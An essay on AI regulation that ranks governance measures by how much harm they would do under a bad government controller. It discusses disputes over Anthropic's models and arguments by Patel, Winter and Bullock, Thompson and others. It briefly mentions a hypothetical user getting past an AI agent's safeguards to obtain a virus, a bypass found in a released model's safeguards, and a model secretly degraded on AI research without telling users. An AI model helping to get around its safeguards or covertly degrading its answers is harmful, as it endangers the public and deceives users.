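Winter and Bullock's list consists mostly of ways for a government to learn. Besides disclosure, reporting, whistleblower protection and government evaluations, they want audits, better hiring, security standards for AI companies and definitions that agencies can update. Most of the list still looks robust. Their suggestion that the government make security standards a condition of federal grants and contracts is weaker, because it would give a department another requirement to use against a supplier it dislikes.

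Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend more government oversight of AI companies and limits on the government's own use of AI. They recommend both because they expect danger from company heads as well as presidents. They want technical experts in the legislature, not only in the executive branch. They would bar government AI from serving partisan interests, require the military to buy its AI from several suppliers, and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup.

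Limits on government use of AI move up the ranking more than any other goal, because they matter a great deal under a bad controller, though little under a faithful one, who would mostly behave that way anyway. According to Forethought's policy post, a single Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. The post suggests putting limits into the yearly defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. By the post's own account, some rules would slow the military's adoption of AI, which matters if rivals don't slow down.

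A leader may be powerful enough to remove the rules that bind them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede this, but they hope that some safeguards will be beyond any one leader's reach, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try.

| Goal | What a bad controller gains | How much is new | Move | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | A choice of whom to sue | Little | Up | Argument; SB 53 is under a year old |
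| Confidential reports | Early knowledge, and a chance to bury bad news | Some | Level | Argument; older cases of misused records |
| Whistleblower protection | Secrets and names, if he runs the only channel | Little | Up | Argument |
| Testing institutes | A first look at new models | Some | Level | Argument; one American case |
| Approving or blocking releases | Control over what a company can sell, and when | Much | Down | Argument; the Pentagon dispute is similar |
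| Emergency powers | Fast orders against one company | Some | Far down | Evidence, from one administration |
| Location checks on chips | A map of chips abroad | Little | Level | Argument; disputed evidence on export licenses |
| Remote limits on chips | An off switch | Nearly all | Far down | Argument |
| Single national project | Sole access to the strongest AI | Nearly all | Furthest down | Argument |
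| International coordination | Information and respectability | Little | Up | Argument; one discouraging precedent |
| Liability law | Almost nothing | Little | Up | Argument; the 2008 immunity law |
| Limits on government's own use of AI | Nothing | None | Furthest up | Argument |

Only the rank of emergency powers rests mainly on evidence, and the main case, the Anthropic dispute, divided the courts. The national project is ranked last based on reasoning about AI systems that don't exist yet. SB 53 has not yet been through a change of controller, because California's governor, whose emergency office receives the confidential reports, doesn't leave office until January 2027.

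### Should an agency be able to change the definitions?

All of these laws must define which models they cover. Winter and Bullock want an agency to define "frontier model" and keep the definition up to date. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, an agency could have corrected the figure much faster than legislators, who would have needed another bill that would have taken many months if it passed at all.

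A hostile controller would also want the freedom to change the definition of a covered model. Suppose he runs the agency and dislikes one developer. He could limit the definition to models that have more than a certain number of users and whose maker restricts military use, and only one company might fit. Or he could set a size threshold just above a friendly company's largest model. A captured agency might raise the threshold a little every year. This abuse is hard to spot because everybody agrees that the definition needs regular updates.

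Officials can't move a threshold written into a statute to target a critic. New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But fixed thresholds have the problem Winter and Bullock describe, since smaller models keep getting more capable and capable models will eventually fall below any fixed threshold. Developers can also train a model to just below a known threshold.

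A fixed definition protects people only if it is precise. The law that the Pentagon successfully used against Anthropic had its definition in the statute, but the wording was broad enough to cover a contract dispute. A bad controller can use a vague statute as easily as a flexible rule, and the statute is harder to fix. In New York, an official might also be able to add duties without changing who has to carry them out, because the state's Department of Financial Services has rulemaking and enforcement authority that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad.

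Whether a flexible definition is better depends on what the law does to the models it covers. Suppose flexibility is worth *G* extra points under a faithful controller and does *L* extra points of harm under a bad one. By the break-even formula, it is worth having if the chance of a bad controller is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). For a disclosure law, *G* might be 2 and *L* might be 1, because the worst an official can do is make the wrong company publish a report. The limit is then 67 percent. For a power to block releases, *G* might be 4 and *L* might be 20, which lowers the limit to 17 percent. These values are invented, but the limit will be lower for the blocking power than for the disclosure law with almost any plausible values. So an agency could reasonably decide who has to publish, while the legislature decides whose models the government can block.

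Current law is closer to the reverse. New York set fixed definitions for a law that mostly requires paperwork. The EU left the category of models with "systemic risk" largely to its regulator, which can also have those models recalled. As a safeguard, when the Commission changes the computing threshold for that category, either the European Parliament or the council of member governments can block the change within three months.

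Congress can't copy this because, under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, it can cancel an agency's decision only by passing a measure that the president may veto. A definition that the president likes would survive unless two-thirds of both houses opposed it. Congress could get a similar result by making each update expire after 18 months unless it becomes law, but it passes so few bills that good updates would expire too. Congress could instead delay updates until after the next presidential election, but that might leave a dangerous model uncovered for almost four years. A rule with fewer drawbacks would let the agency change the number but add no other criteria. That would stop an official from writing criteria to fit one company, though the official could still choose the number with a company in mind.

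Winter and Bullock recognize that flexible rules give officials power that voters can't easily check. They would limit how much Congress delegates and keep agencies responsive to Congress and the White House. This helps if an official goes further than the president wants, but if the official is doing what the president wants, White House oversight makes the problem worse. Since *Slaughter*, it has also been much harder for Congress to insulate an agency from the president.

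### When several controllers are safer than one

Spreading a power among several bodies can make misuse much rarer or much more common, depending on how many have to agree. Suppose three bodies each have an independent 20 percent chance of a bad controller. If all three must agree to block a model, the chance that all three are bad is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If any one can block a model alone, the chance that at least one is bad is 49 percent.

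The first arrangement also makes good decisions harder, because one captured body could protect a dangerous model, and all three would be faithful only 51 percent of the time. It suits powers that do a lot of harm when the wrong people control them, such as emergency shutdowns, but it suits them less well if there is no time to consult anyone.

A safety report is harder to bury when several bodies receive it, because all of them would have to stay silent. But any one of them can leak it or use it against the company. Extra recipients therefore make sense when the main fear is a cover-up, but not when the report would help someone build a weapon. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would stop one state from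 burying a report, though a single break-in might expose all the reports.

The 0.8 percent figure is correct only if the bodies go bad independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance of some event that makes all three go bad at once, and that each still has a 20 percent chance of going bad overall. The chance that all three are bad is then about 10 percent, more than twelve times higher. Adding a fourth or fifth body would hardly lower it.

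Federal agencies are the clearest example, since one president appoints the heads of most of them. States are more independent, but national elections move them together. In November 2026 Democrats gained six governorships and five state attorney general offices on the same night they took both houses of Congress. A change of party doesn't make a controller bad, but these results show how many controllers can change at once.

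States run by different people can still leave the same gap in their laws. New York's RAISE Act excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and California uses the same definition. If a federal agency used AI dangerously but with its own lawyers' approval, neither state's law would treat the danger as a catastrophic risk.

Congress could also end the states' role in regulating AI altogether. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would originally have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline in November that would override only weaker state laws and keep stricter ones. Companies can fairly complain about having to follow many different rules, but under the original version, one bad federal controller could leave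 those duties unenforced everywhere. Trahan's version would let California and New York keep enforcing their own.

Private auditors have different employers but may share the same customers, so if developers choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor loses business in every state at once. Winter and Bullock note that the best-known plans for private regulators still depend on a government office to grant and revoke their licenses. Whoever controls that office can remove any auditors they dislike.

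Courts are one of the better safeguards because they add a controller whom the president can't dismiss. But they are slow, and a government with several legal powers may need to win only once, as it did against Anthropic.

Allied governments are probably the most independent, because they answer to different voters. Britain's testers would have no reason to hide a flaw in an American model to please an American president. But most of the leading developers are American, and the testers get much of their access through voluntary arrangements, so a president who wanted less foreign scrutiny of a model could ask its developer to stop sharing it.

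## Does fear of a bad successor prove too much?

Ranking governance goals by who might control the resulting institutions assumes that some of the goals are worth pursuing. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that any large AI regulator would be worth having. In his March 2026 essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he argues that the terms people use to discuss AI risk, such as "catastrophic risk," "mass persuasion risk," "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk," are so vague that a law built on them would hand a power-hungry leader a "fully loaded bazooka."

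Suppose a chatbot tells users that the president's tariffs are a mistake. Officials could call it manipulative and block it. If another model refuses to help with mass surveillance, they could call it a threat to national security. They would not have to break the law openly in either case, because they could argue that its wording covered their actions.

### Punishing uses instead of approving models

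Patel would regulate what people do with AI and mostly leave the technology alone. He compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which led to aerial bombing and chemical weapons. Free societies made rules about those weapons without putting every factory under government control. He would ban destructive acts that would be unacceptable from a human, such as a cyberattack, and pass separate laws against government abuses such as an AI-powered surveillance state.

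A bad controller would gain much less from rules like these. To convict someone of a cyberattack, a prosecutor has to persuade a jury that somebody carried one out or tried to. Developers wouldn't need permission to release a model, so an official couldn't hurt them just by being slow.

But for some harms, punishment comes too late. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a teenager, angry about a romantic rejection, who gets around an AI agent's safeguards and has it find a laboratory that will make a deadly virus and mail it to him. Convicting him after he releases the virus wouldn't help the people it infects.

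Catching him earlier would mean watching what people ask AI systems to do, which would also create records for a bad controller to inherit. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander recalls that OpenAI had banned the account of someone who later killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided not to. Canada's AI minister then summoned its executives to discuss when to report users to the police. A strict law on uses would probably push companies to read and report more conversations. A successor could use a file of flagged conversations much as officials used the 1940 census, because it contains information about the public, whereas a licensing agency inspects a few companies.

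Patel also concedes that bans on uses would not solve one problem. Safety work costs money and slows a developer down, so a careful company falls behind its rivals unless they have to be careful too. He accepts that regulation could help with this and that governments will regulate AI in some way whatever he thinks, but he says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that wouldn't be a huge temptation to anyone who wanted to control society. His objection to approval powers is good, but he offers only a partial replacement for them.

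### An earlier argument with no tyrant in it

A 2023 forum post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, makes a related argument in four short stories. Two of them involve a fictional regulator, the AI and ML Safety Administration.

In the first story, a safety researcher thinks her company's new model may have dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager orders her to drop the question and fix the model's trouble recognizing faces, because an outdated rule requires the fix for approval. In the second, a small group can't get permission for a harmless safety experiment, while big AI companies and defense contractors easily get approval for huge computing projects. The regulator knows those companies and wrote its forms with them in mind.

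The third story begins with a hit film about an AI that kills everyone. The frightened public demands action, and the United States shuts down its AI companies. Researchers move to countries that care less about safety, and the danger returns within one to four years. In the fourth story, a licensing rule outlaws the most useful open-source models, so everybody has to buy AI from a few large companies, which come to run much of the economy and dictate policy to the government.

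The post presents these stories as patterns rather than predictions, and some of them can't happen together, but it says to expect more than one if heavy regulation passes. Its evidence is thin, citing the ethics boards that review research on human subjects and US environmental reviews, which exempt some oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones. To show that regulation would make extinction more likely, the post would also have to weigh these costs against the chance that a regulator would stop dangerous models. It claims only to list costs that supporters of regulation should consider.

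Patel's argument depends on there being a leader who wants power. The officials in these stories mostly follow their procedures, so the harm happens under a faithful controller. In the licensing example, an analyst who enters 10 points in the faithful row has already assumed that the stories are wrong, or that the agency does enough good to outweigh the harm they describe. To test that assumption, the analyst has to look at how well similar regulators have worked when nobody was abusing them, since better estimates of who will win the next election don't help.

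### Oversight by the people one is worried about

Winter and Bullock discuss the fear of abuse in two places and answer it differently in each. They first consider the objection that a government given new powers may use them where they aren't needed. They admit that they can't promise nobody will abuse new powers, but think it short-sighted to deliberately weaken regulators for that reason. They would rely on elected officials to restrain overzealous agencies, which in the United States means oversight by Congress and the White House.

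That works for some bad controllers and fails for others.

| Who misuses the agency | White House oversight | Congressional oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff, by overreaching | Strong, since the president can dismiss its head | Useful |
| An industry that has captured it | Works unless the White House is captured too | Works unless Congress is captured too |
| A hostile president | No protection | Depends on who controls the two houses |
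| An authoritarian successor | No protection | None once he controls Congress |

In the third row, White House oversight makes the abuse easier, as it would with flexible definitions, but Congress could still help stop it. Even if Congress can't override the president's veto to repeal the agency's powers, either house can refuse to pass the agency's next budget. Funding the agency through developers' fees would weaken this check. Hearings are a less powerful tool because an official can ignore a subpoena, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute him.

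They offer oversight as a reply to the worry about overzealous regulators, and treat a government that entrenches itself and illegally punishes its enemies as a separate objection. They say this possibility should seriously limit the powers governments get, which is why they leave out broader emergency powers. They argue that many other measures improve a government's ability to protect people more than its ability to threaten them. This reply is better than oversight because it still works when the president is the problem. But it does little to answer Patel, who objects mainly to the kind of regulator they would postpone.

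They also suggest allowing governments to use only "law-following" AI. This would require tests of whether a system refuses illegal orders, and legislators would bar officials from using systems that do badly. If the systems did refuse such orders, they could restrain a president whom no official dared to refuse. But many abuses rest on a disputed reading of the law, as the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records did. An AI that accepted the government lawyers' reading would have complied.

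Winter and Bullock want AI that refuses some orders, but Patel fears that officials will ban such AI as an "autonomy risk." Lawmakers who want to require AI to refuse illegal orders would need to put that requirement in the same text that gives a regulator power over models that escape human control. Otherwise, the regulator could use that power against models that refuse illegal orders.

### Judging who decides and what they decide

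After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen remarked that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) responds as one of the people criticized, having called for more government oversight for years.

Wiblin says that people care both whether the government makes a decision and what it decides. Someone might support a law that lets a city's fire chief close streets for public safety. If the chief then closes streets at random and demands bribes from drivers, the same person can object without hypocrisy. Wiblin admits that the two judgments can conflict. He might think that cities should control zoning but that the current mayor, who blocks all new housing, is doing harm. He would then have to weigh the best general process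 against its results in this case.

This answers the hypocrisy charge. But supporters of the fire chief's power may still have been unwise to create it, because when they wrote the law they could have asked who the next chief might be and whether anyone could stop him from taking bribes. That is closer to Patel's complaint that Anthropic and the AI safety community were naive to ask for regulation. Counting possible controllers is a way to consider the bad mayor before choosing the process.

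In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson attacks Anthropic from the other direction. He asks who should set the limits on military AI if not an elected Congress and president. Voters can't remove Dario Amodei, yet Anthropic's contract would let him restrict what the military does. Thompson shares the worry about surveillance, since many old protections existed only because spying on everyone took too much work, and AI removes that work. He wants new laws and stronger oversight because he thinks relying on an unelected executive leads to an even more despotic future.

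His other argument is about power. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that powerful, an AI company is building a rival to the US military, and no government would put up with a company that had nuclear weapons and set conditions on their use. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. Noah Smith agrees, writing that a state must have a monopoly on force, and that if a few companies controlled superintelligent AI, their chief executives would be warlords and every government would answer to them.

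Wiblin replies that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful governments do to telling people to accept it. He also doubts that this fear explains the Pentagon's behavior. A government that thought companies were building private nuclear weapons would presumably make rules for the whole industry and ask Congress for a law. Instead, the government punished one company over its contract and made a deal with a competitor.

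Thompson's position has a tension too. He wants new surveillance laws, but a government that does whatever its strength allows can ignore them. If laws can restrain the government, they can also protect a company that refuses a contract. He could reply that laws restrain governments until the stakes are high enough, but the stakes of AI surveillance might be that high.

Patel answers the nuclear comparison by arguing that several companies can build leading models, so the government can buy from another one. He agrees that if only one organization could build robot armies and take over the world, that organization shouldn't be a private company. His disagreement with Thompson and Smith therefore depends partly on how many developers stay close to the lead, which people can observe, unlike the intentions of a future president.

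Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, makes the best case for democratic control. He points out that even obvious-sounding limits need interpretation. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defense, somebody must decide what counts as autonomous, and whether parking a fleet off the coast of a hostile country is defensive. Luckey thinks those decisions belong to people voters can dismiss. Patel makes nearly the same complaint about laws. Both say that a loosely worded limit gives power to whoever interprets it, but Luckey worries about executives having that power, while Patel worries about presidents.

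Wiblin accepts that the military has a practical reason to avoid suppliers who set moral conditions, and that this might justify ending the contract. But he says the contract didn't let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly, and the government accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI. He also cites a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies' limits on military use as said the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll shows that the limits were popular, but not that a company should set them.

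Luckey's case depends on voters being able to remove a bad leader. That works well against a hostile administration, which has to face an election within four years, even if the damage to a company comes much sooner. But an authoritarian successor would stay in office whatever voters think, so someone who believes in elected control still has a reason to keep some decisions away from the executive, particularly those that could help a president avoid the next election.

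### Tax offices and armies

A tyrant could do much more harm with a tax office or an army than with a team of AI testers. If the possibility of a bad successor were enough to reject an institution, we would have to reject tax offices and armies too.

People do worry about who will control these institutions, and they respond by limiting them. The framers of the US Constitution feared a standing army, so they barred Congress from funding one for more than two years at a time. In 1972 Richard Nixon's White House gave the head of the tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate, and Walters locked it in a safe. Congress made tax returns confidential in 1976, and in 1998 made it a crime for a president to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer.

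The charge of proving too much applies to anyone who treats possible abuse as a sufficient reason to reject an institution, but not to someone who weighs the harm by its probability. A government can hardly function without taxes, and a tyrant who inherited no tax office would quickly create one, so the office's benefit is enormous and the harm it adds is fairly small. The break-even probability of a bad controller is therefore close to 100 percent. An army adds more harm, but a country without one may lose its independence. An AI licensing agency might be less dangerous than an army and still fail the test, because nobody has shown that a country needs such an agency.

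Patel says he can't imagine a regulator built on these concepts that leaders wouldn't abuse. He doesn't claim that the possibility of abuse is enough to reject a regulator, so he needs a reason to expect worse from AI regulators than from tax collectors, and his essay offers several.

The most important difference is how much AI will do. Patel predicts that within 20 years, AI systems will make up 99 percent of the workforce in the military, the government and private companies, and that people will get information and voting advice through them. A regulator that could decide how those systems behave would have a say in nearly everything. If his forecast is right, this is a bigger power than taxation, but the argument is much weaker if AI ends up as one important industry among many.

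Another reason is that people can refuse, as Walters did. Patel mentions the East German border guards who refused to shoot in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. An army of obedient AI systems would have no such people. That is a reason to limit the AI a government uses. It applies to an agency that tests private companies' models only if the agency can ban models that refuse orders. It is also not settled that AI will be obedient, since developers can train it to refuse.

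Tax inspectors and AI reviewers also differ in a way that Patel only touches on. A tax inspector examines income that somebody has already earned, so records can prove him wrong. An AI reviewer predicts harm from a model that nobody has used yet, and if he blocks it, nobody can find out whether the harm would have happened. Drug regulators have the same problem, but they can ask for trials with agreed measures of success. Tests for AI models are newer and less settled, which makes it easier for a reviewer to be dishonest. Precise thresholds for deaths and damages, like those in Anthropic's draft bill, help somewhat, but an official still has to predict whether a model will cross them.

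On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes the opposite side, arguing that people judge AI rules by a harsher standard than other rules. He defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to jointly regulate AI by tracking chips. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register with the government and accept inspections. The US already has similar rules for factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they haven't created a police state. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying they are to work in. He adds that the Trump administration introduced several strict chip rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers, and that he hadn't seen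 Plan A's critics object to them.

The comparison is a good answer to people who think inspections lead straight to dictatorship. It is weaker evidence about a bad successor, because the United States has never had an authoritarian government that could turn its drug rules against people. Plan A would also eventually let either country halt the chips' work at any time, whereas the pills people already have still work after a drug inspector closes a factory. Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in exchange make them publish their research so that others could build equally good ones. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the ban and skip the publishing requirement.

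### When the government has nothing prepared

People who refuse to create an agency because they fear who will control it later may get something worse in a crisis. Winter and Bullock worry about this happening with unprepared governments, and the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable is the best example so far.

The policy writer Dean Ball, who says he is predisposed to sympathize with the Trump administration, describes in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* how export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models. The June executive order on AI testing explicitly declined to authorize mandatory licensing. Anthropic released Fable, a heavily restricted version of its powerful model Mythos, without an explicit go-ahead from the government. A few days later, officials learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards and demanded that the company withdraw it. Anthropic did not, so the government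 imposed export controls that barred both models to anyone who wasn't a "U.S. person." Anthropic had no way to check that, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

If this account is right, the government used export law rather than the June order to force the suspension. It still isn't clear that this was misuse. Ball repeatedly says that outsiders don't know how serious the flaw was or exactly what officials asked for. Astral Codex Ten treats the episode as a temporary ban over fears of hacking and terrorism, which ended when Anthropic promised more safeguards.

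Ball compares this with how the Food and Drug Administration rejects a drug. The law lists the reasons the agency may give, and the agency has to explain its decision in writing. The drug's maker can appeal inside the agency and then in court. Ball doesn't want an FDA for AI, but he thinks a law from Congress that limits both companies and the government would be better than what happened. In his view, White House officials with little time, little technical background and a grudge against the company were making a technical judgment.

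That description also shows why capacity alone would not have been enough. The government already had a center that tested AI models, but the important decisions were apparently made elsewhere, and a bigger budget wouldn't have forced anyone to consult the center.

A new agency might not displace the cruder powers either. Export controls would still exist, and a hostile administration could use whichever law suited it, as the Pentagon did when it labeled Anthropic under two laws. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new process the only way to take a model off the market for safety reasons. If there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis during the agency's life, and an improvised ban does 15 points of harm while an orderly one does 5, an exclusive process would avert 2 points of harm on average. That would raise the licensing agency's expected value from 4.8 to 6.8, provided the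 original estimate of its benefit didn't already include this. If officials can still use export controls, the new process may avert no harm.

The 2023 forum post treats public panic as a reason to distrust regulation, while Winter and Bullock treat it as a reason to prepare. Both seem right about how frightened governments behave. A legislature can prepare without creating approval powers in advance by deciding now what officials would have to prove in a crisis, and to whom.

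### Companies are controllers too

If no agency decides whether a model is safe to release, the developer's managers decide. They can have bad motives or bad successors too, so an analyst who asks who will run the agency should also ask who will run the company.

Winter and Bullock argue that companies put their shareholders first, that some are legally obliged to, and that clever corporate structures meant to prevent this have "failed spectacularly." The companies' record is more mixed. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But CAIS's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, also reports that the company removed a core safety commitment. A company's managers can drop a voluntary commitment whenever they want, without asking a legislature.

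A company can also misuse its control without anyone noticing. Ball recounts that when Anthropic released Fable, it secretly made the model worse at research on advanced AI. Users thought they were getting its best answers, while the system was altering both their requests and its replies. Anthropic quickly reversed this after complaints. Once customers found out, they could complain and switch to a competitor, which is more than they can do about a government agency.

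Harm from companies already belongs in the calculation, because it determines how much good an agency can do. Suppose the licensing agency adds 2 points under a faithful official when developers are careful and 42 when they are reckless. With a 20 percent chance that they are reckless, the average is 10 points, as in the earlier example. With the agency's added harm under an authoritarian successor still at 30, changing only the chance of reckless developers gives these results:

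| Chance that developers are reckless | Agency's value under a faithful official | Break-even chance of an authoritarian successor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 6% |
| 20% | 10 | 25% |
| 40% | 18 | 38% |

Two people who agree about the next president can still reach opposite conclusions about the agency because they disagree about executives. Patel trusts competition among many companies more than Smith does, and the table shows how much that difference affects their conclusions.

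Patel himself says that competition is a limited safeguard. Even if the three leading companies all refused to help with mass surveillance, others would match their current models within about 12 months, and the government could buy from one of them or run an open-source model. A company's refusal can delay an abuse and help establish that it is unacceptable, but Patel thinks only laws and norms that restrict the government itself can prevent it for good.

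The calculation in the table also assumes that officials and executives go bad independently. In one version of AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the team behind Plan A, the leading company and the most ambitious parts of the government gradually merge and share the gains. A licensing agency would then approve whatever the company wanted and could keep out the company's competitors. Reckless developers would no longer make the agency more valuable, because the people it was supposed to restrain would be running it.
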